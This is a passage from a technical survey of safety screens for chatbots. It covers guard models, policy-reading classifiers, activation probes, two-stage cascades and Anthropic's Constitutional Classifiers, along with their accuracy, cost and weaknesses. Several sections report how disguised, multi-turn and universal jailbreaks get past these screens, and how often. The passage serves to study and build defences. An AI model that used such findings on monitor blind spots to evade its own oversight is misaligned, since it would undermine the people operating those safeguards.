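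A larger guard model isn't necessarily much better. Across seven English tests of classifying requests, the smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 88.1%, and the largest, with eight billion, had 90.0%. Llama Guard 3, also with eight billion parameters, averaged 79.4%. Some of the gap between Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 reflects how closely each model's categories matched those of the tests. Qwen3Guard's averages also use the better of its two modes for each test.

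NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 guard model assesses the request and the answer together but labels each separately. In an example from NVIDIA, a user sends a photograph and asks how to steal money "from here", and the chatbot declines. The guard model labels the request unsafe and the answer safe. A screen that gave the whole exchange one label might block an appropriate refusal.

When given a custom policy, Nemotron 3.5 can write out its reasoning before the verdict. Companies with unusual products can also train their own adaptable guard model, as Roblox did for its gaming platform. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes Roblox's model, Roblox Guard 1.0, which checks both requests and answers.

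### Small classifiers that mark the decisive words

Guard models have become more flexible, but a conventional classifier can be hundreds of times smaller and still do well on the kind of text it was trained on. It can also give some explanation of its verdicts. Islam and Surdeanu built LEG, the explainable classifier whose F1 fell sharply on ToxicChat, in sizes from 22 million to 304 million parameters. One part decides whether a request is safe, and another marks the words that support the decision. The second part should mark "kill" in "How to kill someone?" but not in "How to kill a computer process?"

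Existing datasets didn't mark which words made a prompt unsafe, so the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find them. They asked it why people considered each prompt safe and why people considered it unsafe, and had it list the relevant words each time. One of the two questions always had a false premise. If the model rejected that premise and accepted the true one, the researchers kept the words that appeared in both answers. If it accepted the false premise, they used only the prompt's overall label.

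On NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset, the largest LEG model had an F1 of 87.5%, compared with 86.8% for an eight-billion-parameter guard model trained on the same data. Learning to mark words didn't lower LEG's F1. A version without that task scored 87.4% on Aegis 2.0 and 61.2% on ToxicChat, where LEG scored 70.0%.

To test whether the marked words influenced the verdict, the researchers hid them and ran the classifier again. On Aegis 2.0, hiding the most important word cut F1 from 87.8% to 66.1%, and hiding three cut it to 37.8%. For a LEG model trained and tested on another collection, WildGuardMix, hiding three words cut F1 only from 88.0% to 77.7%. The marked words matter, but on WildGuardMix they account for only part of the decision. They also don't show which rule a request broke. If LEG marked "neighbour's" and "away" in a question about opening a door, a reviewer would still have to work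 out that the problem was burglary.

Small classifiers are particularly attractive for services with heavy traffic. *How Reddit Built a LLM Guardrails Platform* (Akiri, 2025) describes a central service that checks what goes into the language models behind Reddit's products. It looks for harassment, sexual and violent content, and attempts to manipulate the models. The service returns a score for each category, and each product can have its own rules for using the scores. Reddit uses the service to block requests as well as record them.

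Reddit developed the service because the safeguards that came with existing models caused false positives on its traffic, where users write in many different ways and ask many technical questions. Akiri reports that 99% of checks take less than 25 milliseconds, a delay few users would notice. It also reports an F1 of 97%, which can't be compared with LEG's without knowing which prompts Reddit used.

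### gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b, named for their approximate parameter counts in billions. A developer supplies a policy and the text to judge, which can be a request, an answer or a whole conversation. The model writes out its reasoning and then a conclusion. Because the policy is part of the input, a revised policy applies from the next request.

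The models are a public implementation of Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner with reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it text to imitate. The model received a policy and a text, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It earned a reward when its verdict matched the judgment of human experts, which made similar reasoning more likely.

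A policy-reading classifier also learns from labelled examples, but it is supposed to learn how to apply any policy it is given, rather than just what one policy prohibits. To encourage this, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a nine-billion-parameter classifier on policies that contradicted one another. If a joke containing a swear word breaks one policy but complies with another, a model that memorises a single verdict on the joke will sometimes be wrong, so it has to use the policy to classify the joke correctly in both cases.

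Some policy-reading classifiers return a score instead of written reasoning. *Guardrails*, Mozilla.ai's catalogue of screening tools, includes one that compares the probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to whether a text breaks the policy. *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026) shows developers how to use Shieldstral, which also returns a score. Unlike a bare verdict, a score lets a developer adjust the threshold without changing the policy.

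OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner partly to manage the release of new models, often starting with a strict policy and relaxing it after seeing what risks arise in practice. Changing the policy takes less time than retraining a classifier. When Anthropic rewrote its biology rules for Fable 5, a policy-reading classifier could have used the new rules without retraining, though Anthropic would still have needed time to write and test them.

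This flexibility requires a lot of computing power. Safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches before October 2025. It also takes time. If a model writes 200 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second, the user waits two seconds, or 80 times Reddit's 25 milliseconds. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI reduces the computing power needed by having small classifiers select the content that Safety Reasoner reviews.

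### One policy and two borderline requests

The hardware shop's policy shows how much can depend on a few words. Suppose the chatbot receives these two requests:

- **Bike:** "I've lost the key to my bike lock. How can I get it off?"
- **Novel:** "In my novel, a thief opens an office door without a key. How would she do it?"

The shop considers four versions of a rule. The verdicts are those that a careful reader would probably reach:

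| Rule | Bike | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Flag requests for ways to open a lock without its key. | Flag | Flag |
| Flag requests for ways to open a lock without its key, unless the lock belongs to the user. | No flag | Flag |
| Flag requests for ways to open a lock without its key if the user plans to break in or steal. | No flag | No flag |
| Flag requests for ways to open a lock without its key if they involve breaking in or stealing. | No flag | Flag |

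The last two rules look almost the same, but they differ when a novelist who isn't planning a burglary writes about a thief who is. An employee could easily write one rule while meaning the other. A human reviewer might notice the problem and ask which was meant, whereas a policy-reading classifier would apply the rule as written to thousands of requests before anyone saw the results.

Fixing one error can also create another. The second rule solves the cyclist's problem, but it flags someone whose flatmate is locked out of her room and has asked for help. The shop could add an exception for people who have the owner's permission, but the policy would soon need several exceptions and a rule for users who don't mention who owns the lock.

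Chakrabarti and colleagues note that large platforms already write very exact rules for their frontline reviewers, who mostly aren't allowed to use discretion. Such rules suit a policy-reading classifier, but small differences in phrasing may change its verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. The researchers cite earlier work that found such inconsistencies when language models moderated content from a written policy.

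Before adopting a new version, the shop should therefore test it on requests that people have already labelled. A few hundred might be enough to reveal the novelist's problem, far fewer than the shop would need to train a classifier well. But the shop still needs some labels, and it must update them whenever it changes its mind about a case.

### Does reading the policy work better?

OpenAI's published tests don't compare classifiers trained on examples with classifiers that read a policy, because every model tested read a policy. In one internal test, each model received several policies at once and had to judge a text correctly under all of them. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), Safety Reasoner did this for 52.2% of texts, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model for 46.3% and GPT-5 with reasoning for 43.2%.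 The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model had scored 32.5% before OpenAI trained it to apply policies.

These percentages look low partly because a mistake on any one policy made the result for the whole text wrong. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would get all ten right for about 46% of texts. The test shows that training a model to apply policies helps, and that a specialised model can beat a much more capable general one.

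Two public test sets, ToxicChat and one that OpenAI released in 2022, allow a rough comparison with trained classifiers. The figures come from OpenAI, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, and Islam and Surdeanu.

| Classifier | Source of its rules | F1, 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Written policy | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Written policy | 82.9% | 79.9% |
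| Safety Reasoner | Written policy | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | Written policy | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | Training on Qwen's categories | 81.3% | 82.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Training on Meta's categories | 79.5% | 53.8% |
| ToxicChat-T5-Large | Training on ToxicChat | Not reported | 82.2% |
| LEG, largest version | Training on ToxicChat | Not reported | 78.6% |

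On the 2022 set, the best policy-reading models slightly outperform the trained classifiers. They had an advantage, because OpenAI gave them its internal policies and the set's labels follow OpenAI's categories. On ToxicChat, two trained classifiers outperform all the policy-reading models. One of them, ToxicChat-T5-Large, has 770 million parameters. LEG has 304 million and nearly matches gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which is roughly 400 times larger.

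Small differences in the table don't mean much. The research teams may have used different releases of ToxicChat, and in strict mode Qwen3Guard's F1 on the 2022 set was only 68.8%. The gap between Llama Guard 3 and the others on ToxicChat is too large to dismiss. Llama Guard 3 was trained on a different definition of harm from the one ToxicChat's labellers applied. A classifier's score seems to depend more on whether its rules match the labels than on whether it learned those rules from examples or reads them in a policy.

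That also limits what a written policy can achieve. For ToxicChat, OpenAI used a short prompt based on its own policies. The two classifiers trained on ToxicChat had thousands of decisions to learn from, including habits that the labellers may never have written down. Only a classifier trained on examples can copy the labellers' consistent departures from the written rules.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It recommends considering a dedicated classifier for more complex risks, but also recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for nuanced subjects that small classifiers handle badly. This advice is consistent if the choice depends on how many good labels a company has. A company with a settled policy and plenty of labelled traffic has good reason to train a classifier. A company facing a new kind of fraud, with a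 dozen examples and rules that change every week, would do better to write a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard to apply.

Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research in which equally accurate classifiers gave the same text different labels because of minor choices during training. When Islam and Surdeanu trained the largest version of LEG on WildGuardMix three times, changing only the random starting point, its F1 on ToxicChat had a standard deviation of about three percentage points. A borderline request could get a different verdict after a routine retraining, even if the policy stayed the same.

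### Whether to trust the written reasoning

Written reasoning is one of the main attractions of the newer classifiers, but it doesn't always improve the verdict. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, which covers an earlier model, recommends reasoning for complex or unfamiliar policies and a faster mode without it for standard categories. NVIDIA later tested Nemotron 3.5 in both modes on nine sets of custom rules. Reasoning raised the score on five, lowered it on three and made no difference on one. The score rose from 0.72 to 0.83 with rules for a game developer but fell from 0.86 to 0.73 with rules for a film production company. Developers should therefore test both modes on their own policy before committing to the extra computation.

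The reasoning may also fail to show why a model reached its verdict. OpenAI did not directly train gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning to look a certain way, because it wants developers to see how the model interprets a policy. It warns that the reasoning may therefore include invented content and may not reflect the developer's policy. A model could cite a rule that isn't in the policy and still reach the right verdict, because its training rewarded the verdict.

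A survey by Google researchers, summarised in Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, cites evidence that human moderators are more likely to accept a wrong explanation when it is fluent. A reviewer who reads the model's reasoning before the request may therefore repeat the model's mistake.

A developer can test an explanation much as LEG's developers tested theirs. If gpt-oss-safeguard flags the novelist's request and cites the rule about breaking in, the developer can delete that rule and run the request again. If the model still flags the request and no other rule applies, the cited rule probably wasn't the reason.

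## Reading the model's own activations and screening in stages

An embedding screen or a guard model has to process each request separately, even though the deployed model will process the same text. A probe is a small classifier that avoids this duplication by reading the deployed model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Since the model computes those numbers anyway, a company can score every token of every conversation with very little extra computation.

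In some tests, probes do about as well as language models that cost thousands of times more to run. But they can flag harmless questions about dangerous subjects, and attackers who adapt to them still get past them. Probes are most useful as the first stage of a cascade, in which a probe checks everything and a larger classifier examines only the doubtful cases.

### Why a probe costs so little

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe, the simplest kind, puts such a list, x, into the formula that logistic regression applies to an embedding:

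p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Developers fit the weights w and the number b to labelled examples and leave the main model unchanged. The logit, w·x + b, is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when p is below 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much computation screening takes for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, over 20,000 times as many as the probe. At the same rate, even Reflex-Guard's small sentence encoder, which caused most of that screen's delay, would need about 66 million.

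The activations may also contain more useful information than an embedding. The deployed model is usually far larger than a sentence encoder, and its activations for each token reflect the conversation so far. The request "Yes, do that for all of them" can therefore produce different activations after a question about wedding invitations than after one about fake bank emails.

A probe can cause a noticeable delay even though it does little arithmetic. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, using Beam, a language model from their company, Reflection AI. They served 64 users at once and released each token only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared a GPU with the model, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU reduced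 the loss to 0.6% but required five GPUs instead of four.

A company can avoid waiting for the probe if it doesn't need the probe to stop an answer immediately. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that can run a probe before the next token, so that it can stop the answer, or alongside the model, so that it causes no delay. With the first option, the developer must also decide whether the answer should continue or stop when the probe takes too long.

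Only someone with access to a model's activations can build a probe, which usually rules out businesses that use a closed model through its developer's servers. A probe is also specific to one model, so a company has to train a new probe whenever it replaces the model. A guard model works with any model's text, and it may become cheaper to run. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that a chip they have designed but not yet built would return a verdict in a millisecond or less.

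A related method needs only the model's token probabilities. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared how likely a model was to begin its answer by refusing and by agreeing. The model could reuse its computation on the request, so the check took about as long as producing one token. Across eight models, the average F1 ranged from 79% to 86%, close to the same models' scores when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful.

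### Finding a harmful passage in a long text

A linear probe gives a score for each token, but the company needs one decision for the whole text. Averaging the scores dilutes a short harmful passage, much as pooling does in an embedding. Suppose a user pastes in 10,000 tokens, of which 100 are a request for a program that steals passwords and the rest are ordinary code. The probe's logit is 3 for each token of the request and −2 for each of the others. The average is (100 × 3 − 9,900 × 2)/10,000 = −1.95, which gives a p of 0.12, whereas the request alone would give 0.95.

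Taking the highest token score solves this problem but makes the screen sensitive to a single stray value. A compromise is to average the logits within a short window, slide the window along the text and keep the highest result. The next table compares the three rules on the example and on 10,000 tokens of harmless code in which one token has a logit of 3.

| Rule | Text with a harmful passage | Harmless text with one stray token |
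|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Highest single token | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Highest average of ten neighbouring tokens | 0.95 | 0.18 |

Only the rolling average separates the two texts. A similar method, the exponential moving average, mixes each new logit z into a running score s:

new s = α × z + (1 − α) × old s

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the score changes. The software stores only one number between tokens, which is convenient while a model is generating text. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe with a 16-token window but ran it with a moving average.

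Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly code.

They also tested attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. A small network transforms each token's activations, and the probe uses the result to calculate a harm value and a weight for the token. The score is the weighted average of the harm values. The weights help, but in a very long text, many small weights on harmless tokens can still outweigh a few large weights on harmful ones. The researchers' main new design, here called the rolling attention probe, calculates the weighted average within each window of ten tokens and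 uses the highest average as the score.

| Screen | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
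| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The averaging probe caught most short harmful prompts but missed nearly every long one. The moving average caught the long ones but also flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts, because a longer text gives a probe more chances to reach the threshold by accident. The rolling attention probe made few errors of either kind. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but it took 22 times the computing resources because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

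The last column combines nine kinds of error, including the three shown. A false flag on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss and 25 times as much as a false flag on a harmless question about security. A company that gave misses more weight might rank the screens differently.

Google also searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. The best one performed about as well as the rolling attention probe. Like one of the researchers' other designs, it used the highest token scores instead of an average.

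None of this gives much protection against attackers who adapt to the screen. The rolling attention probe missed only 2.4% of prompts that used known jailbreaks, but it missed 42% of prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to disguise them and 26% of conversations that became harmful over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% and 14% of these, respectively. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They tested only checks on what users send, not on the model's answers. Their findings still helped Google deploy probes in Gemini, where it is useful to detect undisguised harmful requests and recycled jailbreaks with little compute.

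### One probe for many languages

A classifier trained mostly on English can miss a harmful request in Thai or Ukrainian that it would catch in English. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) looked for a layer where a sentence and its translation have similar activations. A probe trained on English at that layer should then also work in other languages.

They averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens and gave every layer a score:

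score = average similarity of translations − average similarity of unrelated sentences

The subtraction matters because some layers produce similar activations for all sentences. If translations have an average similarity of 0.90 and unrelated sentences 0.85, the layer scores 0.05. A layer with similarities of 0.80 and 0.30 scores 0.50 and is much more useful. In Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, layer 57 of 81 had the highest score. The researchers trained a small neural network on its activations, using 2,800 examples translated into half of their 73 test languages. On four sets of toxic text, this layer averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 59% to 68% for three other layers.

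OmniGuard's average accuracy was 86% across 53 natural languages and 73% across 20 artificial codes. It classified a set of prompts in 0.04 seconds, compared with 4.85 seconds for the fastest separate guard model, though the 0.04 seconds excludes the main model's own processing time. Verma and colleagues built similar probes for images and audio, which were 88% and 93% accurate.

The accuracy figures probably overstate how well OmniGuard works. Some of the test sets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, so a screen that flagged everything would score 100% on them. On two translated sets that also contain harmless text, OmniGuard scored 76.7% and 75.1%, slightly below the 78.3% and 76.5% of PolyGuard, a guard model trained on many languages, so its advantage there was that it needed less computation. OmniGuard also depends on how well the main model handles a language,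 and because it averages activations over all the tokens, it would probably be less accurate on long documents.

### Harmless questions about dangerous subjects

Embeddings capture a request's subject better than the user's intent, and probes can have the same weakness. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five open models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions per model, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests. On a broad test, the probes separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.996.

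Schwarz then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same subject. For example, a request to analyse a malicious program after a break-in shares much of its vocabulary with a request to adapt the program for a new attack. At their original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones (69 of 70 for the Llama probe).

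In most pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner. But a harmless question about explosives might score higher than a harmful one about shoplifting, so no single threshold could separate all the pairs well. Even with thresholds chosen on similar pairs, the average of the two error rates was 23% to 33%. The same probes rarely flagged the harmless prompts in XSTest, many of which use alarming words innocently. Apparently, the probes could distinguish killing a program from killing a person but had no reliable way to distinguish legitimate security work from an attack.

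The training data seems to be a large part of the problem. A probe trained only on harmful requests and everyday instructions can do well in training by recognising dangerous subjects. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs for three of the models, the probes recovered the distinction. Classifiers that used only the words in the requests also did worse on the pairs, so the fault isn't specific to activations. A company that builds a probe should therefore include plenty of legitimate questions about the subjects it wants to screen in the training data. Even then, activations can't show whether the user has permission to test a network.

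### Judging an answer while the model writes it

A separate guard model that checks an answer as it is written has to run again for every token, often on an unfinished sentence, while a check on the finished answer comes too late to interrupt it. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a compromise that checks the answer at the end of each sentence and withholds text from the user until that text passes the check.

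An answer that starts out harmless can become harmful in the next paragraph. The screen in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) is trained to predict whether the likely continuations are harmful, so it can act before any harmful text appears. It caught more unsafe answers in time than a comparable screen that looks for the point where harm begins. A screen that relies on predictions can also stop an answer that would have stayed harmless.

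Probes use so little compute that they can score every token, but they are hard to train for this because the labels often apply to a whole exchange. For example, two answers might begin with the same paragraph about how locks work, after which one explains how to fit a lock and the other explains how to burgle a particular house. The first exchange is labelled "harmless" and the second "harmful". Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful.

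Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores. If z is a token's smoothed logit, its weight in training is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all the tokens. For three tokens with logits of −4, −2 and 3, the weights are about 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%. In the burglary answer, training therefore hardly penalises the probe for rating the opening as harmless. In the answer about fitting a lock, one confident false alarm would receive nearly all the weight, which is appropriate because a single flag can end an answer. Combining these weights with smoothing let through fewer attacks than using either alone.

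Alfano and colleagues instead labelled the parts of each conversation. They took long sessions in which a model uses software tools and had a language model divide them into "chunks", each containing one request, action or explanation. The language model then labelled each chunk by answering a series of policy questions about it. They trained their probe, which has about 350,000 parameters, on more than a million of these labels. The probe keeps a running summary of the session, so each score can reflect earlier messages.

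They compared the probe with Kimi K3, a large open model that read the text and scored each chunk. Both had thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Part of this gap arose because the probe flagged more readily, including 10.8% of harmless chunks, against 7.2% for Kimi K3. But the probe still did better when they compared the two across the same range of false positive rates. On whole sessions the two were much closer, catching 94.1% and 92.6% of harmful ones, so the probe's main advantage was in finding where in a session the harm occurred.

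Of the 2,828 harmful sessions, the probe's first flag came during the first harmful chunk in 1,586, before it in 279, and after it in 795. The probe never flagged the other 168. An agent can do real damage in the late cases because it may already have run a harmful command.

The language models were better at avoiding false alarms on single requests. At a stricter setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful cybersecurity requests and flagged 2.0% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%. If one request in a thousand were harmful, about 3% of the probe's flags would be correct, compared with about 31% of Kimi K3's. The 31% figure is uncertain because it depends on a single false flag among 750 harmless requests. Even so, the difference is a good reason to have a language model check a probe's flags.

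Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated system had already carried out against Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of all attempts succeeded. With it, 0.56% would have succeeded without raising a flag by the end of the turn. The attacking system had received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show what would happen if attackers could adapt to it.

### The cost of a cascade

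If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of a cascade's two stages and r is the share of traffic that the first passes on, the average cost per exchange is

cost = c₁ + r × c₂

Suppose the first stage uses a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passes on 10% of the traffic. If running the second stage on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, or 57% less. The first stage accounts for 0.33/0.43, or about 77%, of the cascade's compute because it runs on every exchange.

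To save much more, a company has to make the first stage cheaper. Even if the first stage passed on nothing, the total cost would fall only from 0.43 to 0.33. Replacing it with a probe that costs almost nothing and passes on 5.5% of traffic would cut the total to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43.

Screening in stages saves computation but misses some additional harmful requests. In this invented example, a company receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first stage sends 98% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones to the second stage. The second stage flags 95% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

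| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Passed to the second stage | 980 | 99,900 |
| Flagged by the second stage | 931 | 999 |

The cascade's recall is 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%. As with an embedding screen used as a first check, later stages can't catch the 20 harmful requests that the first stage let through, so the first stage's threshold should be low.

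The combined false positive rate is 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.1%, far below that of the first stage alone. In practice, the rate may be higher, because the second stage receives only the harmless requests that the first stage flagged, and the features that caused those errors may cause errors in the second stage too. The cascade works better if the two stages tend to make different mistakes.

Kramár and colleagues' cascade saves computation at both ends of the scale. It has two thresholds:

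- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the request passes.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the screen flags the request.
- If the score is in between, a language model decides.

With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, a request to sort a spreadsheet might score 0.01 and pass immediately. An explicit request for software that steals passwords might score 0.97 and be flagged immediately. A question about which of a company's network ports are open might score 0.4, and the language model would assess whether the user seems to be protecting the network or attacking it.

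The best version sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Sending more cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash made the results worse, which suggests the probe was more reliable on the cases where it was most confident. Another version was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

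An upper threshold is riskier for subjects where a probe confuses legitimate work with misuse, because no later stage reviews the probe's most confident mistakes. Anthropic's cascade instead sends every suspicious exchange to the second stage. OpenAI's cascade also has two stages. Its small classifiers select texts by subject for Safety Reasoner to review, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for attempts to get harmful help.

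### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published two generations of a system that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version used separate classifiers for requests and answers, which Anthropic trained on examples that language models had generated from a written constitution.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but also caused the 0.38-point rise in refusals and the 23.7% rise in computing costs mentioned earlier. When the company offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of a set of forbidden questions, participants found one.

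Cunningham and colleagues (2026) developed the second generation in three steps. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that judges the answer together with the request. This change roughly halved the rate of serious breaches but raised the computing cost by 50%.

To reduce the compute needed, they then built a cascade of two classifiers. The first, about a third the size of the second, checked every exchange and passed on about 10%, the same proportions as in the worked example above. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier. A factor of 3 came from a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier, so using two stages accounted for only part of the saving.

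Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe that reads all the layers of the deployed model. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to obtain weapons information, the probe stopped more attacks than the small classifier and nearly as many as the larger one. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

The probe and the larger classifier also made less similar errors than the two classifiers did, so combining them worked better than using either alone. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the larger classifier examines the exchange, and the final logit is

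z = 0.55 × (probe's logit) + 0.45 × (classifier's logit)

Suppose a chemistry student's question gets a logit of 2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier. Their weighted sum is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, which corresponds to a p of 0.33. The classifier's score, which points to a harmless question, outweighs the probe's, which points to a harmful one, so with a threshold of 0.5 the student would get an answer.

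In the background tests in which the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests, the probe sent about 5.5% on for a second check. Out of a million requests, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 flags, so more than 99% of the requests the probe sent on were not flagged. If the probe had acted alone at the same threshold, it would have blocked about one request in 18.

The next table compares the four systems the researchers tested. The first is their reconstruction of the 2025 design. A serious breach again means substantial answers to more than five of the eight weapons questions.

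| System | Relative computing cost | Serious breaches | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

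The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. This makes it practical to screen every exchange, including those of users who will never ask about weapons.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's comparison suggests. The company describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38-point increase measured in 2025. But the reconstructed version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one. These rates come from different periods and different Claude models, so small differences between them may not be due to the classifiers.

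The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious breach, after 30 hours of work. None found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. But if the final system had been as vulnerable as the cascade before it, 198,000 queries would have produced between one and two serious breaches on average, so finding one is consistent with no improvement over the cascade. The older design's rate would have produced between three and four, so the improvement over that design is more likely to be real.

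Results from reward programmes also depend on who takes part. No participant found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in full detail when it was protected by the intermediate cascade of two classifiers. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this cascade, after substantial effort and with automated tools. They don't say whether the same experts could break the final system.

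## What tests of screening systems show

Most of the figures in the previous section come from companies and researchers who tested their own screens on their own data, so the figures are hard to compare. Public test sets make comparison possible because anyone can run any screen on the same labelled requests. Scores on these sets differ widely between guard models, but they are a poor guide to how well a screen will work once deployed. Some models with excellent scores miss most of the harmful requests in a new set, and even a leading model could flag many more harmless requests than harmful ones in ordinary traffic.

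### Three public test sets

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the closest of the three to real use. It contains 10,166 opening messages that people sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. About 7.1% of the messages were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks. More than 99% were in English. Four researchers labelled the messages. To save work, they treated a message as harmless without reading it if Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, gave it a very low score. In a trial, this shortcut missed one of 48 toxic messages.

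WildGuardTest is a largely synthetic set of 1,725 requests paired with answers. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had language models write requests, some plain and others worded as jailbreaks, and answers that complied or refused. Three people judged whether each request was harmful, whether its answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal, so developers can use the set to test a screen on requests, answers or both.

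*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-blocking with 250 safe questions, 25 of each of ten kinds, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" The researchers designed the set for chatbots, not for separate screens, and found that an early version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions. The set also includes 200 unsafe prompts, mostly small edits of the safe ones, to expose models that answer everything. The researchers say that these prompts are not a full test of safety. A screen could catch all 200 and still miss many harmful requests of other kinds.

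F1 scores on different test sets aren't directly comparable, because F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts in each set. A program that flagged every prompt would score 0.62 on XSTest and 0.13 on ToxicChat.

### The Artificial Analysis comparison

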